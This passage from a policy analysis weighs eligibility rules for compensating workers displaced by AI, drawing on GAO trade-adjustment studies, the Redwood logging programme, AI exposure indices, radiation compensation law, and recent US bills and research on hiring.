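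| Further criterion, after three certified petitions | Increase in eligible workers, 69 industries | Projected eligible workers, whole programme, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 137% | 233,000 |
| Imports' share of the US market rose 10% in one year | 68% | 175,000 |
| Share rose 15% in one year | 39% | 150,000 |
| Share rose 20% in one year | 31% | 144,000 |
| Share rose 15% in one year and also rose in the two other years | 9% | No projection |

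The range is so wide because these industries had laid off far more people than the programme had certified. With no further criterion, about 237 workers would have qualified for every 100 certified, so each industry that passes adds many new people. For example, an industry that has laid off 10,000 workers, 4,000 of them already certified, adds 6,000 if it passes and none if it narrowly fails.

Many industries also had increases in import share close to the thresholds, so a small change in a threshold changed the result for many of them. Among the 69 industries, imports' share of the market rose by an average of 6 per cent in 2003, 13 per cent in 2004 and 3.5 per cent in 2005, with standard deviations of 11, 30 and 14 points, so increases of 10 to 20 per cent were common. Requiring growth in all three years had the greatest effect, removing about three-quarters of the extra workers who had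 qualified under the 15 per cent criterion alone.

A strict criterion may not pick out the industries that trade has hurt most. The criteria measure percentage increases in the import share, so an industry where imports hold 10 per cent of the market passes the 15 per cent test when they reach 11.5 per cent, while one where they already hold 80 per cent passes only when they reach 92 per cent. GAO recognised this and suggested that the criteria could vary by industry. A threshold for AI would have the same problem if it measured growth in use, because an occupation that automated early would show little further growth.

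GAO could not tell how many of the extra workers had lost their jobs to trade. Some probably had, but worked at firms where nobody filed a petition. Others had lost their jobs for different reasons. Officials told GAO that even in the clothing industry, which imports had hit hard, they had refused some petitions because the employer had moved the work elsewhere in the United States.

The figures are also weak, though the order of the results is more reliable than any single number. The 69 industries were all in manufacturing and were not a random sample. They were included because their codes matched, as the petitions used an older industry classification than the layoff and trade statistics. The layoff figures left out cuts of fewer than 50 people and covered about half of all permanent layoffs in 2003, so the increases are probably understated. Statisticians had also withheld about 40 per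 cent of the layoff data, and GAO filled the gaps with estimates.

Several of the practical problems that GAO listed apply equally to an AI list:

- **Duration.** A short certification forces officials to investigate the same industry repeatedly and leaves workers unsure whether it is still in force. A long one goes on paying after conditions change.
- **Breadth.** Men's footwear as a whole might fail the test while casual shoes or boots would pass it. Narrower categories exclude more unaffected workers but mean more investigations.
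- **Notice.** A petition tells officials which firm is involved. Under an industry rule nobody files one, so officials may never hear of a small layoff. Even for large layoffs, an earlier GAO study estimated that employers gave the required notice in only 36 per cent of cases.
- **Verification.** Some firms make both listed and unlisted products, and someone has to establish who worked on which. Officials already took an average of 32 days to decide a petition, so these checks would have to be quicker to save any time.

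GAO also considered relying on another agency's decisions. When the US imposes duties on unfairly priced imports, the International Trade Commission has already found that those imports injured a US industry, so the programme could treat that industry as certified. But the Commission looks at sales and profits as well as jobs, and its findings can cover very narrow products. One order covered a single dye, carbazole violet pigment 23, and a worker at a pigment factory may be unable to show that she made it. More than half of the orders were for iron and steel, where workers had already filed hundreds of petitions. A drafter who borrows a list of industries affected by AI should check what the list was meant to measure.

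### The Redwood programme

The clearest example of a conclusive presumption in US law concerned loggers in northern California. In *Public Law 95-250* (1978), the U.S. Congress added 48,000 acres to Redwood National Park, nearly doubling its size and ending logging on the land. Timber provided about 17 per cent of jobs in Humboldt County and 25 per cent in Del Norte County, the two counties around the park. Opposition from unions, timber companies and local governments had stalled the bill, and Congress included generous help for workers partly to get it passed. DeForest (1999) notes in *Watershed Restoration, Jobs-in-the-Woods, and Community Assistance*, an evaluation for the US Forest Service, that legislators wrote the worker provisions after the hearings had ended.

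The Redwood Employee Protection Program first tested the employer. Three kinds qualified:

- a company harvesting redwood that owned at least 3 per cent of the land Congress was adding to the park
- a sawmill or other wood processor in the two counties that had obtained at least 15 per cent of its raw wood from such a company in 1977, or that such a company wholly owned
- a contractor for such a company whose employees had spent at least 15 per cent of their 1977 hours on work connected with that land.

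The worker then had to show a connection with the employer, normally a year's service with seniority under a union agreement, or 1,000 hours of work between January 1977 and the passage of the law. If she did, the law "conclusively presumed" that any layoff between 31 May 1977 and 30 September 1980 was due to the park, unless she had lost the job for a reason that would bar her from unemployment benefits. The period began ten months before the law passed, so it also covered layoffs made in anticipation of it.

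Those who qualified received roughly their full take-home pay for a period equal to their time in the industry, ending no later than September 1984. Workers who would turn 60 by then could receive it until they were 65. Others could take a lump sum of up to 72 weeks' pay. President Carter objected to these provisions as he signed the bill, arguing that the government should treat equally everyone who loses a job through no fault of their own (Carter 1978, *Redwood National Park Expansion Bill Statement on Signing H.R. 3813 Into Law*).

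Far more people qualified than Congress had expected. Forecasts from 1977 and 1978 predicted the direct loss of about 700 to 1,330 jobs. By December 1988, according to GAO's *Dislocated Workers* (1993), 5,867 people had applied and the programme had spent about $104 million on 3,500 of them, almost $30,000 each. Those 3,500 recipients were equivalent to more than two-fifths of all the timber workers in the two counties in 1978. DeForest gives the original authorisation as $25 million, but the Act also allowed "such sums as may be required", so total spending depended on how many people the timber companies laid off.

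GAO's *Congress Should Scale Down Redwood Employee Program Benefits* (1980) estimated that 30 per cent or more of those who qualified had done so during temporary stoppages. Bad weather, road closures and routine maintenance had always interrupted logging, but under the presumption the resulting layoffs counted as losses caused by the park. Workers also qualified after a lockout over a trade dispute, and some after resigning. The employer tests also excluded people whom the park had clearly harmed. Workers at a mill that had obtained 14 per cent of its wood from the affected companies got nothing under the presumption. Neither did the staff of businesses outside the timber industry that lost their customers. Eligibility based on place alone would have covered those businesses, along with everyone else in the two counties.

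The benefits also changed which workers left. *Unemployment Compensation, Trade Act Worker Adjustment Assistance* (Ahart, 1980), testimony that GAO gave to a House subcommittee, describes one employer at which 46 of the 47 workers aged 55 or over had asked to be laid off. Seniority normally protects older workers from layoffs, but these workers seemed to be using it to get laid off first. Union representatives generally denied that the benefits had reduced anyone's willingness to work.

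GAO advised Congress to delete the presumption. The Labor Department replied that the law was clear and gave it no power to tighten the rule. But GAO also criticised the department for certifying whole companies when only some of their operations had suffered. How the workers fared is largely unknown, because the records no longer existed when GAO returned in 1993. GAO found that only 432 of the 3,500 had entered retraining, partly because the department took 14 months to issue the retraining rules.

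The presumption's end date was equally firm. In *Cavender v. Donovan* (1985), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered the claim of Helen Cavender, who had resigned in May 1981 to follow her husband to a job in Oregon. She argued that he had moved because of a layoff covered by the Redwood law. The judges accepted that her move might be related to the park in a social sense, but refused her claim because the presumption had ended seven months before she resigned and the park had not affected her own job.

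### Speed and certainty against wrong payments

The size of the benefits contributed more to the Redwood programme's cost than the presumption, which critics blamed. If officials had excluded the 30 per cent who qualified during temporary stoppages, and each of them had cost the average amount, the programme would still have spent about $73 million, nearly three times the original authorisation. The true saving would probably have been smaller, since people on short stoppages soon went back to work. Congress had made a similar promise to railway workers when it merged several bankrupt railways into Conrail. That law covered even losses due to strikes and snowstorms, and benefits could last until age 65. GAO's *Employee Protection Provisions of the Rail Act Need Change* (1979) reported cost estimates of $884 million to $1.7 billion against a fund of $250 million. A presumption attached to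 a modest, short benefit would be a much smaller risk.

A presumption does not guarantee speed either. The Redwood officials did not have to investigate cause, but they still had to classify employers, check service records and calculate individual benefits from past hours and wages. Most workers waited 18 months for their health insurance to begin. A flat weekly amount would have spared officials much of this work. A presumption more dependably gives workers certainty. Most agents could tell from their job and the date whether they qualified, before spending months on a claim.

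The number of wrong payments depends mainly on how many people in the group would have lost their jobs anyway. Suppose employers in an occupation normally lay off 10,000 people a month. If AI adds 2,000, a presumption pays all 12,000 people, though AI displaced only a sixth of them. With a benefit of $10,000, the programme spends $60,000 for each worker it was meant to reach. AI would have to double the layoffs before half the payments were correct. A presumption was easier to justify under the Redwood law, because its employer tests tied the group to particular land that companies could no longer log.

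At the mail-order company, the presumption makes 48 wrong payments to reach 12 people whom a main-cause test would miss. A legislator who thinks missing one displaced worker is as bad as paying four others by mistake should be indifferent between the presumption and the main-cause test, and one who worries more about missed workers should prefer the presumption. But on those figures the argument for naming an occupation is weak, because 38 agents who lost their jobs when a client left would be paid, while warehouse staff who lost theirs for the same reason would get nothing.

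A drafter can limit the damage by listing an occupation only while its layoffs run at, for example, twice their usual rate. Layoffs also double in recessions, so the comparison should be with similar occupations that AI has barely affected. A Simpson Timber executive complained that nobody could tell the workers who lost their jobs because of the park from those who lost them in the recession of the early 1980s. With any such threshold, as with GAO's, a small change in the figures will admit or exclude whole groups of people, so the rule should also let workers outside the listed groups claim individually. The Redwood law allowed this, at least on paper, by letting the Secretary of Labor find that the park had harmed a particular worker.

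The same law also contains a cap worth borrowing. It limited how many of a contractor's employees could receive benefits in any week, in proportion to the share of the firm's 1977 hours worked on the park land. A similar cap at the mail-order company, set at AI's one-fifth share of the layoffs, would limit payments to 12 of the 60 agents. Someone would still have to work out AI's share and choose the 12 agents.

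## Using an AI exposure index to decide who qualifies

An AI exposure index scores how much of an occupation's work AI could do or is already doing. These scores could justify making some occupations eligible for compensation and not others, such as court reporters but not cooks. Using an index requires no evidence from employers, and it covers nearly every job. But a benefit rule would use it to decide individual claims, and economists developed these indices to study the labour market as a whole.

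### How researchers build an index

Most US indices start from O\*NET, a Labor Department database that describes each occupation as a list of tasks. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) rated 19,265 tasks by whether a language model like the ones behind ChatGPT could at least halve the time a person needs, with no loss of quality. A task scored 1 if the model could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need extra software built around it, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores.

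Take an occupation with 20 tasks, of which raters score eight at 1, six at 0.5 and six at 0:

(8 × 1 + 6 × 0.5 + 6 × 0) ÷ 20 = 0.55

If a programme covers occupations that score 0.5 or more, everyone laid off from this occupation qualifies. But if a second rater gives two of the eight fully exposed tasks a 0, because somebody has to check every line the AI produces, the score becomes (6 + 3) ÷ 20 = 0.45. Nobody then qualifies, even though the work and the technology haven't changed.

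Raters commonly disagree that much. People and GPT-4 rated the tasks in 2023 and chose the same rating 65.6 per cent of the time. At that rate they would differ on about seven tasks in 20, though some differences would cancel out. Eloundou and colleagues also acknowledged that their human raters knew the AI models well but had not worked in most of the occupations.

An occupation's score depends on how its tasks are weighted as well as how they are rated. Eloundou and colleagues counted core tasks twice as heavily as supplemental ones. Suppose 12 of the 20 tasks are core, including only three of the eight fully exposed tasks and three of the six half-exposed ones. This weighting lowers the score from 0.55 to 0.48, even though the ratings stay the same.

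The 0.5 for tasks that need extra software is also a choice. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, had seven newer AI models re-rate the tasks, and then counted the US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 under different weights:

| Weight for tasks that need extra software | Workers above 0.5, 2023 ratings | Workers above 0.5, 2026 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 13.9 million |
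| 0.25 | 10.5 million | 23.9 million |
| 0.5 | 36.2 million | 39.0 million |
| 0.75 | 61.5 million | 46.0 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 48.7 million |

The 2023 ratings cover more than thirteen times as many workers in the bottom row as in the top row. Mouchel and colleagues point out that evidence cannot settle the right weight, because the weight expresses how much a speed-up that depends on further software should count today. There is a good case for using a low weight for compensation, because workers cannot have been displaced by software that has not been built.

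Scores for individual occupations also changed a lot. In a version of the 2026 index that Mouchel and colleagues adjusted to match recorded use of Anthropic's AI system Claude, court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05, while paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. With a 0.5 cut-off, a laid-off court reporter would qualify for compensation under the 2023 scores but not under the adjusted 2026 scores. A statute that names an index therefore has to specify which edition applies and who may replace it.

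### Measuring use instead of capability

Newer indices draw on data about what people ask AI systems to do. In March 2026 Anthropic published one called observed exposure. A task counts only if its 2023 rating is 0.5 or 1 and it appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. Tasks that count get full weight if Claude does them automatically and half weight if a person works alongside Claude. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each.

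By the 2023 ratings, AI could speed up 94 per cent of the work in computer and mathematical occupations, but Claude's recorded use covered only 33 per cent. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure, at 75 per cent, and customer service representatives came second, so the mail-order agents would score high on this index. About 30 per cent of US workers, including cooks and bartenders, scored zero.

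Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) used a different method in *Working with AI*. They analysed 200,000 conversations that Americans had with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot between January and September 2024, using another AI model to match each conversation to a list of 332 work activities. For each activity, they measured how often Copilot completed the task and how much of the activity it could handle, then averaged the results across the activities that make up each occupation. Their scores correlate at 0.73 with the 2023 ratings.

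They also scored the user's goal separately from what the AI did. If a plumber asks how to stop a leak, the user's goal is to repair a pipe, while the AI explains how to do it. In 40 per cent of conversations, the two had no work activity in common. A drafter concerned with displacement should prefer the score for the AI's actions, because a high score for users' goals may only mean that workers in an occupation get useful help.

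Exposure scores built from conversations with Claude have their own bias, because they partly reflect who Anthropic's customers are. Computer and mathematical workers make up 3.4 per cent of US employment but account for 32 per cent of consumer conversations with Claude and 52 per cent of business ones, according to *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026). Yin and Ogut found that a hypothetical $10 billion retraining fund that used such scores to choose occupations would send 39 per cent of its money to occupations that did not rank as exposed once the data were reweighted to match the workforce.

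A worse problem for compensation is that usage records describe people who still have jobs, since workers whom AI has replaced no longer send messages to a chatbot. The mail-order company's system would raise Anthropic's score for customer service only if the company had bought it from Anthropic.

### How far the indices agree

*Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.83 across occupations between two widely used indices, one for language models and an older one called AIOE. That is close agreement for research, but the two indices could still produce different lists of eligible occupations. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve and a programme covered the top quarter of occupations, about three in ten of those on one list would be missing from the other. Some indices agree much less, and the one in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) correlates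 negatively with several from before the era of language models.

Even a single method gives different answers in different hands. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave the 2023 rating instructions to three leading AI models, and average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. Agreement between models was as low as 57 per cent. In IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), Yin adds that the share of occupations with high direct exposure ran from 14 to 51 per cent depending on the model. Accountants, for example, scored high with Anthropic's Claude 4.5 and much lower with Google's Gemini 2.5, according to Northwestern's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*

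The choice of index matters more for individual claims than for studies of many occupations. *AI and Jobs* (2025), from the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, tested labour-market outcomes against five exposure measures and got similar results with each. A study of hundreds of occupations averages out the errors in single scores, but an accountant's claim depends entirely on the score for accountants.

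### Whether exposed workers lose jobs or pay

Despite these faults, an index would be worth using if high scores reliably went with job losses, but results so far conflict. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found in payroll records that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations fell by 16 per cent relative to others, while experienced workers' employment held steady. Employers adjusted mainly through jobs rather than pay. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, found that real wage growth in heavily exposed occupations declined by 6.7 per cent after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. If Edlich and Slok are right, a rule that requires a layoff will miss most of the harm.

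Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, though its method could not detect a gap smaller than about one percentage point. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. The Budget Lab at Yale, which has tracked the question since 2025, again found no clear signal in October, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

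Job forecasts offer only slight support for using an exposure index to decide who qualifies. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' projected job growth for 2024 to 2034 is 0.6 points lower for every 10 percentage points of observed exposure. Anthropic found no such link for the 2023 ratings alone.

Exposure scores also reflect things other than AI, so a list of eligible workers based on them would partly be a list of people who work at computers. Exposed jobs are mostly office jobs done on a computer, and Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes evidence that advertised vacancies for them began falling in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, as interest rates rose. In *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025), a survey of 5,762 workers, people in exposed occupations were more likely to use AI at work, but controlling for their use of other workplace technology reduced that link by about a third.

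Kaymak's *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, 2026) shows that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Workers there are taking longer to find new jobs, but they are not losing jobs any faster. An agent at the mail-order company who lost her job when the retail client left may therefore still have been harmed by AI, if the call centres that would once have hired her have stopped hiring. Any test based on why the job ended would exclude her. A programme that extended benefits for unemployed people in exposed occupations, whatever the reason for their layoff, would better address the harm that Kaymak describes.

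### Why high exposure can mean more work

If an AI system halves the time agents spend on each enquiry, the number of agents a company needs still depends on how many enquiries it receives. A company with 100 agents answering 10,000 enquiries a day would need 50 if volume stayed the same. If cheaper answers let it open the service to twice as many customers, it would still need 100, and if volume tripled it would need 150. The exposure score is identical in all three cases. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) gives this growth in demand as one reason why exposure cannot be used to forecast displacement. Other reasons are that customers may want to deal with a person and that institutions may need someone to hold accountable.

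Demand for customer service probably won't grow much as it gets cheaper, because people contact a shop only when they have a problem. Demand for software or legal advice could grow much more. An index that scored only technical capability would rank a programmer above a customer-service agent even if the agent were more likely to lose their job.

Some workers who lose their jobs will recover much more easily than others. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) gave 356 occupations a second score for what they call adaptive capacity. The score gives equal weight to workers' typical savings, how well their skills carry over to other growing occupations, how densely populated their local labour markets are, and the share who are under 55. They then ranked the occupations from 0 to 100.

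| Occupation | AI exposure | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (general) | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |
| Office clerks (general) | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99 | 341,000 |
| Web and digital interface designers | 68% | 100 | 111,000 |

The most exposed quarter of the workforce contains 37.1 million people. Of these, 26.5 million work in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt, and 6.1 million, mostly in clerical jobs, are in the lowest quarter for that capacity. A programme that required both high exposure and low capacity to adapt would cover about a sixth as many people as one that required only high exposure.

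That condition makes sense if the payment is meant to prevent hardship. If it is meant to share the gains from AI with workers who lose out, a financial analyst who loses a good job to AI has as strong a claim as an office clerk. The score also applies to whole occupations, so a 28-year-old secretary with savings gets the same 14 as a 61-year-old colleague with debts. Officials could instead ask applicants for their age and savings. Manning and Aguirre stress that neither of their scores predicts who will lose a job.

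### From a group's layoffs to one worker's claim

Another approach measures how many more people than usual are losing their jobs, rather than what AI could do. Suppose employers would normally lay off 40 of an occupation's 1,000 workers in a year, but this year they lay off 60. The 20 excess layoffs are a third of the total, and AI accounts for them if economists have ruled out other explanations.

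Nobody can tell which 20 they are. Without further information, the chance that AI caused any particular layoff is one in three. The ordinary standard in US civil courts is "more likely than not", meaning a probability above one half. No worker reaches it, so a programme using this standard pays nobody, although a third of the workers lost their jobs to AI. With a full benefit of $10,000, the options compare as follows:

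| Rule | Payments | Total cost | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | None | $0 | Misses all 20 |
| Presumption for the occupation | $10,000 to all 60 | $600,000 | Wrongly pays 40 |
| Payment in proportion to probability | $3,333 to all 60 | $200,000 | Pays 40 people for other losses and gives the 20 a third of theirs |

The standard also creates a cliff at the point where layoffs double. At 7.9 per cent, 39 of 79 layoffs are excess, just under half, and nobody is paid. At 8.1 per cent, 41 of 81 are excess and all 81 workers get the full benefit. Two more layoffs raise the cost from nothing to $810,000. Proportional payment would raise it only from $390,000 to $410,000, so an error in the estimate would do much less damage. The other main advantage of proportional payment is that an employer levy set on the same basis would charge companies for roughly the harm that AI caused.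 Its weakness is that the payments can be small, as with paying each mail-order agent a fifth of the benefit. If AI accounted for only a twentieth of layoffs, the $500 cheques might hardly justify the cost of processing claims.

Better information helps more than a more sophisticated formula. Suppose half of the 1,000 workers are at companies that installed an AI system, and that these companies laid off 40 people while the others laid off the expected 20. Half of the 40 layoffs are then excess. A standard of "at least as likely as not" would pay those 40 people and refuse the other 20. It would reach everyone displaced by AI and wrongly pay 20 people instead of 40.

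The calculation has two serious weaknesses. First, somebody has to estimate the expected rate from past years or from similar occupations that AI has barely affected. If the right figure is 3 per cent instead of 4, the excess share rises from a third to a half. Second, choosing the comparison occupations depends on the exposure index, which economists use to decide which occupations AI has barely affected.

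The other is that the excess is a net figure. If AI caused 30 layoffs and prevented 10 others by helping companies grow, the excess is only 20, yet AI caused half of the 60 layoffs. The excess also leaves out someone whom AI displaced in March but whose company would have closed in October anyway. One third is therefore better read as a minimum. If Kaymak is right that exposed workers are not losing jobs any faster, the excess across the economy is close to zero, and this method would pay exposed workers almost nothing while they searched for months longer than usual.

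### Radiation compensation as a precedent

The US government already pays people on the basis of a probability like this. In 2000 Congress passed the Energy Employees Occupational Illness Compensation Program Act for workers who had built the country's nuclear weapons. Doctors cannot tell from a tumour what caused it, and many of these workers would have developed cancer anyway.

When someone with cancer applies, government scientists first estimate the radiation dose that she received, using badge readings and plant records. Labor Department officials then enter the dose into a computer program, along with details such as her type of cancer, her age at exposure and diagnosis and, for lung cancer, whether she smoked. The program estimates the probability of causation:

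risk from radiation ÷ (risk from radiation + risk from everything else)

For the layoffs above, the same formula gives 2 ÷ (2 + 4), or one third. A claimant receives $150,000 and medical care for the cancer if the result is at least 50 per cent, and neither if it is lower.

This resembles the test that paid none of the 60 workers, but the law treats uncertainty in the claimant's favour. The programme produces a range of estimates because doses and risks are uncertain, and officials use the value at the 99th percentile. A worker whose most likely figure is 20 per cent can qualify if that value reaches 50. Under the same rule, all 60 laid-off workers would receive the full benefit unless economists could rule out an expected rate of 3 per cent with 99 per cent confidence. The programme would therefore pay more people when the data were worse. Congress could justify this generosity for weapons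 workers because the government owned the plants and was responsible for the missing records. With AI the employers hold the records, so a legislature that copied the rule would have reason to charge employers for the extra payments.

The law also lets the government presume that workers qualify, but only when scientists cannot reconstruct individual doses. The government can then place a group of workers in a Special Exposure Cohort, whose members qualify without a dose calculation if they have one of 22 types of cancer and, usually, at least 250 days of work at the site.

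Britain's nuclear industry avoids an all-or-nothing cutoff. Under a scheme that employers and unions agreed, workers receive full compensation if the probability of causation is at least 50 per cent. Lower bands pay three-quarters, a half or a quarter, and workers below 20 per cent receive nothing. At a probability of one-third, workers receive half, which would come to $300,000 for the 60 workers.

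The science is much stronger for radiation than for AI layoffs. Researchers have followed the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki for decades, cancer rates change slowly, and a badge measures an individual's dose. For AI, the closest equivalent to a dose is an exposure score, which is the same for everyone in an occupation and varies with the model that produced it. Layoff rates, unlike cancer rates, can double in a recession. A probability of causation for AI layoffs would be workable for large groups with good comparison data, such as customer-service agents in companies known to have installed a particular kind of system, but little better than a guess elsewhere.

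### The National Workforce Transition Fund Act

Senator Warner's bill, S. 5055, introduced on 21 July 2026, would use indicators to decide which groups get priority for help, without requiring officials to estimate the chance that AI had harmed a given person. The bill names nine kinds of evidence that the Secretary of Labor could use: unemployment insurance claims, wage records, employment trends by occupation, entry-level hiring, employers' reports, disruption in particular sectors, displacement in particular regions, wage losses and exposure to AI. It sets no weights or cut-off.

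The U.S. Senate text says no worker has to show that AI was the "sole or primary cause." Read literally, this rule would still let an official ask whether AI had contributed at all, but that is unlikely because the text also lists "administrable eligibility criteria based on labor market indicators" as a purpose of the fund.

Almost everyone at the mail-order company would have priority without the exposure indicator. The laid-off agents qualify as displaced workers or as recipients of unemployment benefits. The freelancers qualify because their hours have "materially declined", and the trainees because they are entry-level workers facing weaker hiring. Each would also have to need support in moving into stable employment. The exposure indicator matters mainly for workers who still have their jobs, such as the remaining 140 agents.

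Cause does matter for one part of the bill, which would let companies receive grants to retrain or redeploy workers whose jobs they expect AI to affect materially. The employer makes that judgement, and here it has a financial reason to name AI. The bill tries to limit the risk this creates by requiring a written agreement with targets, and repayment if the company breaks it.

The bill offers workers modest direct help through training accounts, grants for courses, training partnerships and support such as child care during a course. Wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when someone takes a lower-paid job, and unemployment benefits appear only among the possible pilot projects. The bill sets no overall split of the money, and a new advisory board would recommend how much to spend on each activity. Sen. Warner's office (2026) says the revenue would come from limiting AI data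 centres' use of bonus depreciation, a tax break that lets companies deduct the cost of equipment immediately. Congress would still have to approve the spending each year.

The bill offers priority rather than a fixed payment, so a mistaken indicator does less harm than a mistaken cut-off would. A court reporter whose occupation the Secretary overlooked could still apply as an unemployed worker. If the fund ran short, though, training places would go by order of priority, and the bill does not specify how the Secretary should rank the priority groups.

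## Including new entrants, children and descendants

Senator Warner's bill would give the mail-order company's would-be trainees priority for training, as entry-level workers. Compensating them is harder because they have not lost a job. The agents' children and later descendants may also grow up poorer because the agents lost their jobs. A rule that covers any of these people needs a way to establish a loss for someone who was never laid off.

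### Young people whom employers did not hire

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for employers. In August 2026 Brynjolfsson and colleagues extended their study of ADP's records to June 2026. They followed firms that appeared in the data every month from January 2021, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees in all, and divided occupations into fifths by the 2023 exposure ratings. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. For every 100 young workers in the exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end, 19 per cent fewer than the 110 there would have been if those jobs had kept pace with the rest. The shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025 on the same measure.

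Experienced workers again showed no comparable gap. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs in both the most and the least exposed occupations, and the drop was at least as large in the most exposed, so dismissals don't explain the gap. It opened because employers hired fewer young workers. If AI is responsible, a programme that pays only after a layoff would miss most of the harm found in this study.

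Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI is responsible, though some of their results point that way. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks outright. Where they mostly use it as a helper, employment was flat or rising. Leaving out technology firms and computer occupations hardly changed the result. Other results are less favourable:

- **Education.** Between the most and least exposed fifths, employment of young workers diverged by about 18 points. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the gap to 9 points, which could mean that something other than AI has hurt graduate jobs. It could also mean that AI does best what universities teach.
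- **The pandemic.** Exposed jobs boomed in 2020 and had fallen back to their earlier position by late 2022. About 13 of the 30 points lost since the 2020 peak only reversed that boom.
- **Other data.** Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13.2 points in ADP's records but only 2.2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. ADP's sample has more big firms and more exposed occupations than the country as a whole.

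Critics have offered several other explanations. In *Looking for the Ladder*, the Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) welcomed the attention to young workers but doubted that AI was the cause. According to Fortune (2026), Google's economists pointed to interest rates, while others blamed over-hiring in technology, remote work or the after-effects of the pandemic. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied that interest rates affect employment overall but poorly explain a fall concentrated among new hires. In their August revision, they compare occupations with similar sensitivity to interest rates and find the same gap. However, the sensitivity measure dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may understate how much higher interest rates affected office work.

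The timing also fits poorly with an AI explanation. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, found in unemployment insurance records that exposed workers' risk of unemployment began rising in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT's release. Once they allowed interest rates to affect exposed occupations differently, the period after the release made no significant difference to that risk. Because these records leave out the many new graduates who cannot claim unemployment benefits, they also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onwards were entering exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and the gaps opened before ChatGPT's release. The dashboard that Governor Newsom ordered in California also relies on unemployment insurance data, so it would leave out many new graduates too.

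Recessions can produce a similar fall in young workers' employment without AI. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used government employment records to compare young and older workers in exposed and other industries. Young workers' employment in exposed industries has fallen by about 16 per cent in relative terms since 2022, compared with about 15 per cent around the 2001 recession and about 18 per cent around that of 2008–09. Older workers in those industries also lost jobs in the earlier downturns, but this time their employment seems to have held up.

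Economists at two regional Federal Reserve banks came closer to the payroll study's conclusions. In the Dallas Fed's *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco found a link between exposure and falling employment only among younger workers, and judged its effect on overall unemployment slight. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* attributed nearly half of the rise in young people's unemployment to AI-related changes in demand for workers, although the share of young people in work also rose. Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise in graduates' unemployment in summer 2026. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not searching added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this wider measure had not risen significantly either.

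These findings are compatible, because a graduate who cannot get a job in customer service or programming may take one in a hotel. Total employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the payroll sample fell by only 2 per cent. Hiring for exposed jobs has probably fallen, and AI probably explains some of the fall, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

### California's "technological cessation in hiring"

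California's SB 951, the law on AI layoff notices, nearly made this kind of loss a legal category. The earliest draft required employers to notify the state of any "technological reduction in hiring or cessation in hiring" due to AI. Legislators soon removed "reduction", so employers would have to report only a complete and permanent end to hiring for an occupation or position.

| Version in 2026 | Part AI must play | What the employer must do |
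|---|---|---|
| Earliest draft | "Due to" AI or other automation | Notify the state of a reduction or an end in hiring |
| April | "Directly and primarily" | Notify the state of an end in hiring |
| May and June | "In whole" | The same |
| Committee text, July | "In whole or in substantial part" | The same |
| Law signed in September | "In whole or in part" | Nothing |

The May and June drafts added that a cessation "does not mean an overall reduction in employment positions". The Assembly's privacy committee found it unclear whether the bill covered a company that had stopped hiring for a job but still employed people in it. Its amendment clarified that the bill did, whether or not total employment fell. Both clarifications are in the enacted text, which also has the loosest causal standard of any version.

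The law keeps that generous definition only for a report. The state's Employment Development Department must tell the legislature by 1 January 2028 how AI is affecting hiring, and the whole provision expires a year later. The law lists four things the report may contain, including a recommendation for a public notice requirement, but the department has to include only one of them.

Even the strongest draft would have done little for the 15 trainees. A company that cancels one autumn intake has not permanently stopped hiring. If it had decided never to hire trainees again, it would have notified the state, not any jobseeker. According to the June analysis, the notice would also have counted only positions that somebody had occupied in the previous quarter and that the employer had decided not to refill. Nobody had yet filled the new trainee places, so the company could truthfully have entered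 zero. Officials could have learned from such notices how many jobs had closed to newcomers, but not whom to pay.

### Which applicant lost which job

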